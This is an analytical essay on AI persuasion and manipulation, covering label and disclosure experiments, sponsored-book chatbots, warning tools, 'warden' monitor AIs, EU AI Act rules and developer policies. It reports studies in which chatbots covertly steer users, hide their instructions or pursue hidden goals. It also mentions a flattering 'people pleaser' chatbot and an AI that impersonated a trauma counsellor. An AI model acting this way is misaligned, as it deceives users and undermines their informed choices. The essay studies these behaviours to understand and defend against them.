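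Experiments on labels have mostly used arguments that don't depend on who is speaking. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, others saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and it didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People did notice the labels, and 92 per cent of those who saw one believed it.

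The participants' response may have been reasonable. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so the label wasn't a good reason to doubt them. Both labels also described the author as an expert, and the data are from 2024. The result might have been different with a plainer label or a public that had grown warier of AI.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plainer label in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

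Most of these participants didn't need the label. Afterwards, 98 to 99 per cent of each group said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People find it harder to recognise an AI from a single message. When Gallegos and colleagues left the author unnamed, 39 per cent of participants thought a human had written the message and 31 per cent thought an AI had. A label would have told many of them something new, but the experiment suggests they wouldn't have used the information.

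Labels have more effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-generated image lowered belief in what the image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are small but make sense, because the label removes one reason to believe the image. A photograph persuades people partly because a camera seems to have been there, much as the counsellor's story persuades them because she seems to have been there.

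The evidence on health messages is mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss. It also cites a study of 554 people in which talking to an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, more so among those who thought they were talking to a human. In both cases the AI argued against misinformation, so people who discounted it because it was an AI probably ended up further from the truth.

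### Saying who pays

Advertisers have long had to tell customers which search results and articles are paid advertising. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether the same kind of notice works when a chatbot promotes the products. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. One in five of the books they saw, picked at random, was "sponsored".

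Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the remaining groups, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups was warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

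Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of each participant's guesses that were right, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
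| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The search engine and the neutral chatbot barely raised that rate, so a conversation doesn't by itself make people buy what the shop is promoting. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did raise it, and the five models were about equally effective.

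The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning. That difference could be due to chance, but the study's margins of error also allow for a true reduction of up to about 12 points. The researchers recruited the group with labels about two weeks after the group without them, so the two might have differed in other ways. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half the participants choosing a sponsored book.

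A "Sponsored" label may do so little because it describes the book and not what the chatbot says about the other books. The chatbots praised sponsored books in superlatives and wrote about 67 more words about each of them, but this praise didn't predict what people chose. The best predictors were the doubts the chatbots raised about the unsponsored books and their flat, brief descriptions of them. These are only correlations, since the chatbots decided when to use each tactic. They fit the case of Bob's four studies, though, because a customer who knows that one book is sponsored still can't see what the chatbot left out about the other four. A rule against false statements wouldn't help her much either, because the chatbots rarely said anything demonstrably false about the sponsored books, although they often made flattering claims that nobody could check.

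Participants in the group with labels could have read the answer off the screen, but their detection score was only 35.1 per cent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion the shop openly announced didn't count as bias.

Participants chose sponsored books at a rate 41 points above chance when the chatbot persuaded openly, but only 21 points above chance when it tried to hide its purpose, partly because it then described the unsponsored books more fully. A shop that cared only about today's sales would therefore let the chatbot persuade openly. It might hide the persuasion if it expected customers or regulators to punish it for steering people, so penalties for visible persuasion could encourage the kind that people are least likely to notice.

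### Why most of those who kept their book stood by it

After choosing, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed what the study was about and which books they had promoted, and offered the same exchange again.

After participants learned in the debriefing how the chatbot had influenced them, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot. If 35 people in every 100 kept their book at first, about 30 still kept it afterwards, so roughly one in seven of those 35 changed their mind. The fall was as large in the group that had seen the labels, which suggests that those participants had not learned from the labels what they learned from the debriefing. The share fell by 3.2 points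 with the neutral chatbot and 1.2 points with the search engine, though the 1.2-point fall could be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. It does count against the idea that the chatbots talked people into books they disliked. But people had a simpler reason to be content. The system found five books that matched the participant's request, all from lists of readers' favourites, and picked one at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was about as likely to suit the participant as any of the others. Customers might regret their choice much more if a company had paid a chatbot to promote a bad pension.

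The exchange also didn't test whether people would rather have had another book. A participant could resent the chatbot and still prefer a novel worth about $7 to a dollar. To find out whether the steering had left her worse off, the researchers would have had to offer her the other four books again with fair descriptions. We also learn little from the two-thirds of participants who had already taken the dollar, because they no longer had a book to give up.

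The debriefing resembles the test of whether someone still endorses a change of mind after learning what caused it, and it has the same weakness, because the participants were judging the book partly by the enthusiasm the chatbot had given them. Their contentment also doesn't show that nobody manipulated them, since Tonya was glad to be safe and Irving had still tricked her. The result is better evidence about harm, because being steered in this shop seems to have done most of those who kept their book little harm that they could notice.

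### Saying what the AI is trying to do

About a third of the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw a card that carried the AI label and also quoted the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion, and an order not to reveal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. The card's estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

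These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They didn't end the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, so the card seems to have changed how they listened.

The researchers presented the chatbot to everyone as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", which strongly hinted at its aim. Participants who had only this hint still shifted their views by about 13 points. People in the election experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and many of them shifted their views too. A listener who could work out the speaker's aim may not think about it while reading a long and helpful answer.

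The card may have worked because it included a line disclosing that somebody had ordered the chatbot to hide its purpose. Few of us would trust a speaker after reading that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of this line from the effect of the rest of the card. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so a card describing its chatbot might make less difference.

The experiment also can't show whether the participants were right to be less persuaded, because the policies have no agreed right answer. The card protected the people who read it if many of the chatbot's claims were false, but they may have learned less than they could have if the claims were mostly true.

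Campaigns have little reason to print such a card voluntarily. Participants who read it thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for them. A campaign that disclosed its instructions would lose half its persuasive effect and some goodwill, while a rival that kept quiet would lose neither. In the furnace market, buyers eventually hold a seller's silence against him because they know he has a certificate. Voters don't yet expect to see a chatbot's instructions, so they won't hold it against a campaign that doesn't show them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosure should be mandatory, and that outsiders should be able to audit it because a campaign could also lie about its purpose.

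Even an honest statement of an AI's purpose would reveal only what someone told it to do. If a company's training methods had made its chatbot lean slightly towards one party, the lean might not appear in the instructions, and the company might not know about it. The man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT could have read all of its instructions without discovering such a lean.

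### Naming the tactic or warning the user

Some researchers have tried to warn people during the conversation. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on an everyday subject, such as managing money. The AI secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest used one that interrupted after the AI's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them, and the hidden aim it served.

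People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for people with the warnings. The warnings worked even though most participants didn't confront the AI. Users questioned its motives or told it to stop manipulating them in only 4.6 per cent of their messages, and 40.5 per cent of messages showed no resistance at all. They seem to have carried on a normal conversation while giving the advice less weight.

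This is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but the tool relied on information it wouldn't have elsewhere. Before each reply, the AI wrote down which tactic it would use and which hidden aim it would serve, and the tool showed this plan to the user. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but this failed. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. This suggests that even tactics visible in the wording, such as flattery and appeals to authority, are hard to label consistently.

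Everyone in that study was also talking to a manipulative AI, so we can't tell whether mistakenly tagging an honest adviser would have put people off good advice.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) did test this in *LLM Wardens*. Each of their 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could advise them privately, but couldn't block messages or see the first AI's reasoning.

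Assistants with hidden goals achieved them 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the assistant it monitored. The drop was clear in every decision except hiring, where it could have been due to chance.

The warden also made people less likely to follow honest assistants. The share of participants who made the right decision with an honest assistant fell by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it made honest advice to choose the fund with the best expected return seem suspect.

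Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. In this study, half the assistants had hidden goals. Suppose that only 10 in every 100 did. The warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions in those 10 conversations and cause about 7.7 in the other 90. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it would do more good than harm only when more than about one assistant in five was manipulative:

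- Bad decisions prevented per 100 conversations with manipulative assistants: 35.0
- Bad decisions caused per 100 conversations with honest assistants: 8.6
- Break-even share of manipulative assistants: 8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) = 20%

This calculation is a rough guide, because the figures come from a small study and some mistakes are more harmful than others. Some people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder sent it the files it needed instead, so refusing did them little harm. Giving a malicious assistant access to their whole home directory could do them a great deal. The calculation suggests using wardens where manipulation is likely or a mistake would be very harmful, and being more hesitant about attaching one to every conversation.

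The warden could work from the conversation alone, unlike Smith and colleagues' classifier, because it had an easier task. It only had to alert the user that something looked wrong, while the classifier had to identify what. The decisions also had better and worse answers, so bad advice was easier to notice than in an argument about what a town owes its shopkeepers.

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. This trust helps the warden protect them, but an AI that people trust to tell them whom to doubt also has a lot of influence over them. If Bob's bakery supplied Alice's warden, she would need an independent check on the warden's advice.

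### What the law requires

European law puts most weight on telling people they are dealing with an AI, the disclosure that had the least effect in these experiments. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know this, unless it is obvious. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026), the notice must come no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

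Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Amendments that took effect in July give companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market, as Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) explains. Readers can't see these marks, so they would help Alice only if her own software detected them and alerted her.

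Deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) must carry a visible label, as must some AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human editor reviews it and takes responsibility for it. The European Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines, and the National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) says a quick human check would not qualify.

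The Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July. They aren't binding, but they go beyond the AI label. According to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), AI agents must disclose who they are acting for as well as that they are AI. A chatbot that texted voters on a candidate's behalf would then have to name the candidate. What a shopping assistant would have to disclose is less clear, since it might be acting at once for the customer, the shop and a publisher who had paid for promotion.

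The guidelines also say that people may know chatbots exist and still not recognise one when they meet it. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did recognise one, but the members of ChangeMyView argued with AI accounts for months before the moderators told them. The duty to disclose is more useful on a forum like that, where people expect to meet humans. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines included bots on social networks among the systems the duty can cover. The draft also said that an exclusion for scientific research would not protect systems whose output people use outside the research, and comments posted on a public forum might well count as such output.

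A separate EU regulation requires more of political advertisers, who must label their advertisements as political and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, they must also explain their main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they propose it as a better model than the AI label. Article 50 requires organisations to tell people when a system is reading their emotions, which is the closest it comes to requiring them to disclose a method. Neither law requires a chatbot to disclose what view it is promoting or what it has left out.

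American rules are patchier. Two federal bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have required labels on AI-generated content, but Congress did not pass them, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness*. California's 2018 law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but an operator can comply by disclosing the bot. In most cases, Utah's 2024 law requires businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI only if the customer asks.

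Many US states have passed laws on AI in election campaigns, but most of these concern deepfakes of candidates. They wouldn't usually cover a chatbot that texts voters a one-sided selection of accurate claims, because it doesn't fake anyone's face or voice. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques whether or not the speaker discloses them.

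## Whether manipulation can be forbidden in practice

The EU's ban on manipulative AI is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. It began as something narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only "subliminal techniques", and only systems intended to modify behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and effects that nobody intended. An AI system now breaks the rule if all four of these conditions hold:

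1. Somebody puts it on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

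The first condition excludes little, but private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt. If Alice has a chatbot write to her neighbours about the street, the ban probably doesn't apply to her, though it still applies to the company that supplied the chatbot. A regulator could treat Bob as a professional user because he has a bakery to protect.

### Technique, decision and harm

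The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) try to define them. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

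The EU chose the broader answer on two points that divide philosophers. Its ban covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, as well as hidden ones. It can also cover manipulation that nobody intended, since the Commission recognises that a system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation led users to rate it higher, as with the flattering chatbot. But the Commission excuses manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took suitable precautions, and it usually excuses a chatbot that makes things up by mistake.

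For the third condition, the Commission borrows from consumer law. Regulators should normally ask whether the technique would impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets, and they don't have to wait until it has done so. In consumer cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, so Bob isn't protected just because his four studies are real. Still, a regulator would have to show that leaving out the other six substantially reduced Alice's ability to decide for herself. The focus on an average person may also leave some political persuasion outside the ban, because a chatbot that changes one vote in 25 could decide an election without changing the average voter's choice.

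The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes the most cases. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A chatbot that encourages suicide or sells fraudulent products would qualify. It is much less clear that a vote against closing a street harms anyone in these ways, even if a machine tricked the voter. The Commission says that harm to society may compound harm to individuals, and it names elections among the sensitive settings where false information can have serious consequences. But it doesn't list a distorted vote as a harm in itself. In *Regulating the Unseen*, a legal analysis of how the ban applies to disinformation, Denemark (2025) calls significant harm an ambiguous concept.

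The same condition permits manipulation for the target's own good. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The chatbot may cause users some discomfort, but the health benefit outweighs it, so the ban doesn't apply. Irving's exaggerations to Tonya would probably be legal for the same reason if an AI had made them. The Act bans manipulation only when both the process and the result are bad, so philosophers who object to the process would say that it leaves out the wrong they care about.

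### The persuasion that stays legal

The European Commission also describes what it calls lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to judge. It may appeal to their emotions as well as their reason. The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, which would surprise most people who have run for office. But persuaders don't have to live up to this description, since the ban applies only to those who meet all four conditions. That leaves a great deal of influence that is neither admirable nor forbidden under Article 5(1)(a):

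- advertisements that use AI to suit each customer's preferences, if they don't exploit people in harmful ways
- a companion app that seems human and keeps its users engaged, if it isn't likely to make them seriously dependent or unwell
- a campaign chatbot that gives voters a one-sided selection of accurate claims
- a shopping assistant that talks people out of one decent novel and into another

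Other laws may still apply. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, so the shopping assistant could comply with the AI Act and still break consumer law. Voters have no equally general protection. The EU's regulation on political advertising restricts the use of personal data to target voters, but a chatbot can send every household the same misleading selection of information without knowing anything about them.

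### Two months of enforcement

The ban has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur) says each case needs its own assessment.

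Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems from companies that also built the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while a national regulator would normally oversee a small firm's campaign chatbot that runs on another company's model. Some countries were slow to prepare. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 member states in March, seven months after the deadline.

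Nobody can yet say whether the ban works. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of forbidden practices, but they said they had little practical experience to judge by. Regulators can open cases themselves or act on complaints. Complaints will work better against open pressure than against hidden influence, because people who don't know they were manipulated won't complain.

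### The rules developers set for their models

Developers can set stricter rules for their own products than the law does. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, though most such measures are voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

Two of the largest developers moved in opposite directions in 2025. The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model reached the top level of persuasion risk if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list. It wanted the framework to cover only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harms also had to be measurable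 and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

That approach is reasonable for a chatbot that shifts opinions by a few points for a few months. It does not address Wei Dai's worry well, because an AI that slowly led people to a false moral theory would not kill anyone, and its effect might never be measured.

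Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model needs extra safeguards if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This condition doesn't set rules for what the model may say to Alice. EU law now requires providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation, which the European Commission classes as a large-scale risk.

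OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution do cover individual conversations. The 2025 Model Spec forbids a model to steer its user towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. The model may write persuasive political material for a user, but may not help to manipulate political views by tailoring that material to exploit particular people or groups. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

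| Rule | What it restricts | Bob's AI sends Alice four of the ten studies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | Manipulation that impairs a decision and causes significant harm | Almost certainly legal |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Pursuing the model's own agenda, or exploiting particular people for political ends | Acceptable, unless the message exploits Alice's weaknesses |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting weaknesses or bypassing reason | Acceptable as advocacy, unless the harm is serious enough for Claude to refuse |
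| Google DeepMind's threshold | Models capable of manipulation that does severe harm | Not relevant to a single message |

Both companies separate what a model does to its user from what it helps the user do to other people. If Alice asks Claude whether closures hurt shops, Claude shouldn't hide six of the studies from her. If Bob asks Claude for a letter that makes his case, leaving those studies out is part of the task, and Anthropic deals with any harm to Alice under its rules on harmful requests. Much like the arrangement between a lawyer and a client, this protects Alice from her own AI but does little to protect her from what Bob's AI writes for him.

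A shop's chatbot doesn't fit neatly on either side, because the customer talks to it but the shop gives it instructions. The models in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment steered customers when told to, so customers couldn't rely on them to refuse. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, came out before Anthropic published the current constitution, so the experiment doesn't test that document.

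A rule against pushing an agenda also fails to cover flattery, which reinforces the views the user already holds. Adam Johnson, who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, told NPR that it had once refused to discuss politics at all, but that when it did discuss the candidates it was "kind of a people pleaser" and spoke well of whatever he already leaned towards. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, warned in the same report that people may leave such conversations more confident without having learned much.

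### Agreements between rivals

Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could agree not to race ahead of each other and not to use some kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt similar norms, or divide into communities that each have their own. He thinks people may want to do this relatively early if they increasingly suspect someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power.

Waiting makes such an agreement harder to reach, because people negotiate by talking. Once Alice suspects Bob's AI of manipulating her, she has reason to suspect its proposed definition of manipulation too. Writing about compromise in general, Christiano also points out that Alice and Bob would both like to promise each other respect while neither knows who will end up more powerful. Once one of them becomes more powerful, that person has less reason to sign.

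Dai replied in 2021 that in a sane civilisation, many people would already be studying how to make and enforce such agreements, including how to define manipulation, but he thought almost nobody was. If someone solved the problem, he wrote, humanity might be able to avoid the worst losses from bad deliberation without first working out how philosophy makes progress. Philosophers, developers and the European Commission have now published definitions, so that part of his complaint is out of date. The part about enforcement is more justified. The Commission can demand documents and impose fines, but two rivals who distrust each other have no such authority above them.

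In the town of 1,000 voters, an AI campaign was worth 20 votes to whichever side ran one. Suppose Alice and Bob promise not to run any, and that a side caught cheating loses 50 votes from disgusted neighbours. Cheating then gains votes on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 40 per cent, because 40 per cent of 50 is 20. A promise not to send AI texts would probably hold, since any household that received one could show it to the others. A promise not to manipulate is weaker, because the accused can always say he was just making his case.

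Rivals will therefore find it easier to agree on limits they can measure. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI to roughly the length and speed of a human debater's messages, its persuasive advantage disappeared. Alice and Bob could agree on a limit like that and check it with a clock, without discussing what manipulation is. But the limit would block good arguments as well as bad ones, and it would favor whichever of them had more friends to knock on doors.

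### A detector that is right nine times in ten

If Alice and Bob do want to forbid manipulation itself, they might let an AI judge the messages. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 per cent of manipulative messages and 90 per cent of honest ones, and that 5 per cent of the messages in the campaign manipulate. Out of 1,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
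| Manipulative | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are manipulative and a detector classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 140 messages, but only 45 of them, or about 32 per cent, would be manipulative, because honest messages outnumber manipulative ones 19 to 1. If 1 per cent of messages were manipulative, about 8 per cent of its flags would be right, and if 10 per cent were, half would be. For nine in ten flags to be right when 5 per cent of messages are manipulative, the detector could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 honest messages, which means classifying about 99.5 per cent of them correctly. Even 90 per cent accuracy is optimistic, judging by how badly Smith and colleagues' classifier did when it had only the text to go on.

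How much the mistakes matter depends on what happens to a flagged message. If Alice just reads it a second time, she loses a minute, and she can mostly trust the rest, because more than 99 per cent of the unflagged messages are honest. If the town deletes flagged messages or fines the senders, about two-thirds of the people it punishes will have done nothing wrong. An agreement that ended at the first flag wouldn't last long, because an honest neighbour who sent 20 messages would have an 88 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

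Judging senders by their whole record would be fairer. An honest campaign that sent 1,000 messages would collect about 100 flags, and one that manipulated in 5 per cent of its messages would collect about 140. If the detector's mistakes were random, chance would rarely move either total by more than 20, so the town could tell the two campaigns apart. It couldn't tell individuals apart this way, because after 20 messages the honest neighbour would have 2 flags on average and the manipulative one 2.8.

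But the mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same people. A father whose child was hit by a car on the street might write about it with great emotion every time, and a detector that mistook emotion for manipulation would flag him every time, leaving him with a worse record than a calm and careful liar.

### Who gets to define it

The father's record points to the main objection to any ban, which is that whoever defines manipulation gains power over other people's speech. Suppose Alice's side and Bob's side send equal numbers of honest messages, and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of those from Alice's side and 15 per cent of those from Bob's. It still classifies 90 per cent of honest messages correctly, as advertised, but Bob's side loses three times as many as Alice's. If Alice's friends run the council that bought the detector, they have little reason to investigate the difference.

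This can happen without any bad faith. A council that thinks the street is dangerous will tend to see photographs of the accidents as information and Bob's warnings about empty shops as scaremongering. Christiano notes that most ways of protecting deliberation would limit some kinds of persuasion, such as buying advertisements or shouting, and so would disadvantage people who have money or whose views sound best in a shouting match. Those people will fight these limits, and may use their advantage while they still have it. They will also complain of censorship, sometimes rightly and sometimes out of self-interest.

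The most promising reply is to give the enforcer less to decide. A rule against false statements of fact requires someone to find out whether the shops' takings fell, which is easier than deciding whether Bob plays on people's fears. The enforcer can still abuse such a rule by choosing whose falsehoods to pursue. American courts are wary even of rules this narrow. In 2012, in *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and four of the justices warned against letting the government draw up a list of subjects on which it could punish false statements. Laws against fraud are less controversial because they cover only lies told for gain or lies that do damage.

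A rule against impersonation is easier to apply evenly, because the enforcer checks who is speaking and can ignore what they argue for. The European Commission's examples of deception include a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. A similar rule would have applied to the AI that posed as a trauma counsellor on ChangeMyView, whichever side of the argument it took.

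A third kind of narrow rule protects people who are least able to protect themselves. Article 5(1)(b), the companion to the EU's main ban, forbids AI systems to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but regulators don't have to prove that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and a system that aims scams at older people. Loneliness and grievances don't count as vulnerabilities under this rule, because anyone may have them. This exclusion leaves out many people who need help, though a regulator may be able to protect them under the main ban. It also safeguards political speech, because a government that could treat grievance as a vulnerability could describe every appeal to discontented voters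 as exploitation.

The narrowest rules name a type of product and don't mention influence. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that from 2 December 2026 the EU will ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. A regulator can apply this ban without a theory of manipulation.

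People considering a broader rule could ask whether they would still want it if their opponents enforced it. Alice and Bob can answer this most honestly before the council election, when neither knows whose friends will win. Both would probably accept rules that stopped an AI from inventing accidents, posing as the fire chief or frightening a confused old man into signing a petition. But neither would be likely to let the other's friends decide which true facts a neighbour may leave out, so Bob could still send Alice only his four studies.

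## Whether deliberation can be shielded from competition

Alice and Bob might agree more easily on where and when the town decides than on what a neighbour may leave out of a letter. They could give the decision to people neither campaign can reach, or stop both campaigns for a while before the vote. Nobody would then have to judge whether a particular message is manipulative. Courts and election authorities already use similar arrangements, and Christiano has suggested more ambitious ones for a world in which AI systems do most of the competing.

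### Juries and silent weekends

In a few trials, the judge sequesters the jury. Jurors live in a hotel, and court officers control whom they speak to and what news they see. O. J. Simpson's jurors lived like this for almost nine months in 1995. Sequestration keeps out newspapers, relatives and bribes, but the lawyers still compete for the jurors' votes in the courtroom, under a judge who decides what evidence they may use. The jurors then discuss the case without the lawyers. A defendant who can afford better lawyers still has some advantage, so money can affect the verdict.

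A court can keep jurors away from the parties because the jurors and the parties are different people. Alice and Bob have a harder problem because they are the parties and also want to work out what they think.

Many countries ban campaigning just before a vote. In France, the ban starts at midnight on the Friday before a Sunday election. This gives voters a day without new messages, but the effects of earlier ones last longer than that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, and in their later experiments about a seventh of AI's effect remained after ten months.

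A ban on campaigning just before an election also favours whoever speaks last. In 2017, documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared online a few hours before the French ban began, which left his team little time to answer. The US Supreme Court saw the same danger in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), when it struck down a law against election-day newspaper editorials. Under that law, someone could make an accusation late the day before, and a newspaper that answered it in the morning would commit a crime.

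### What citizens' assemblies change

A citizens' assembly applies something like the jury's method to public policy. The organisers choose members by lottery, usually so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and sex. The members hear experts, talk in small groups and make recommendations. If Alice's town chose 30 residents this way, she and Bob could both give evidence, but neither could win by sending more leaflets.

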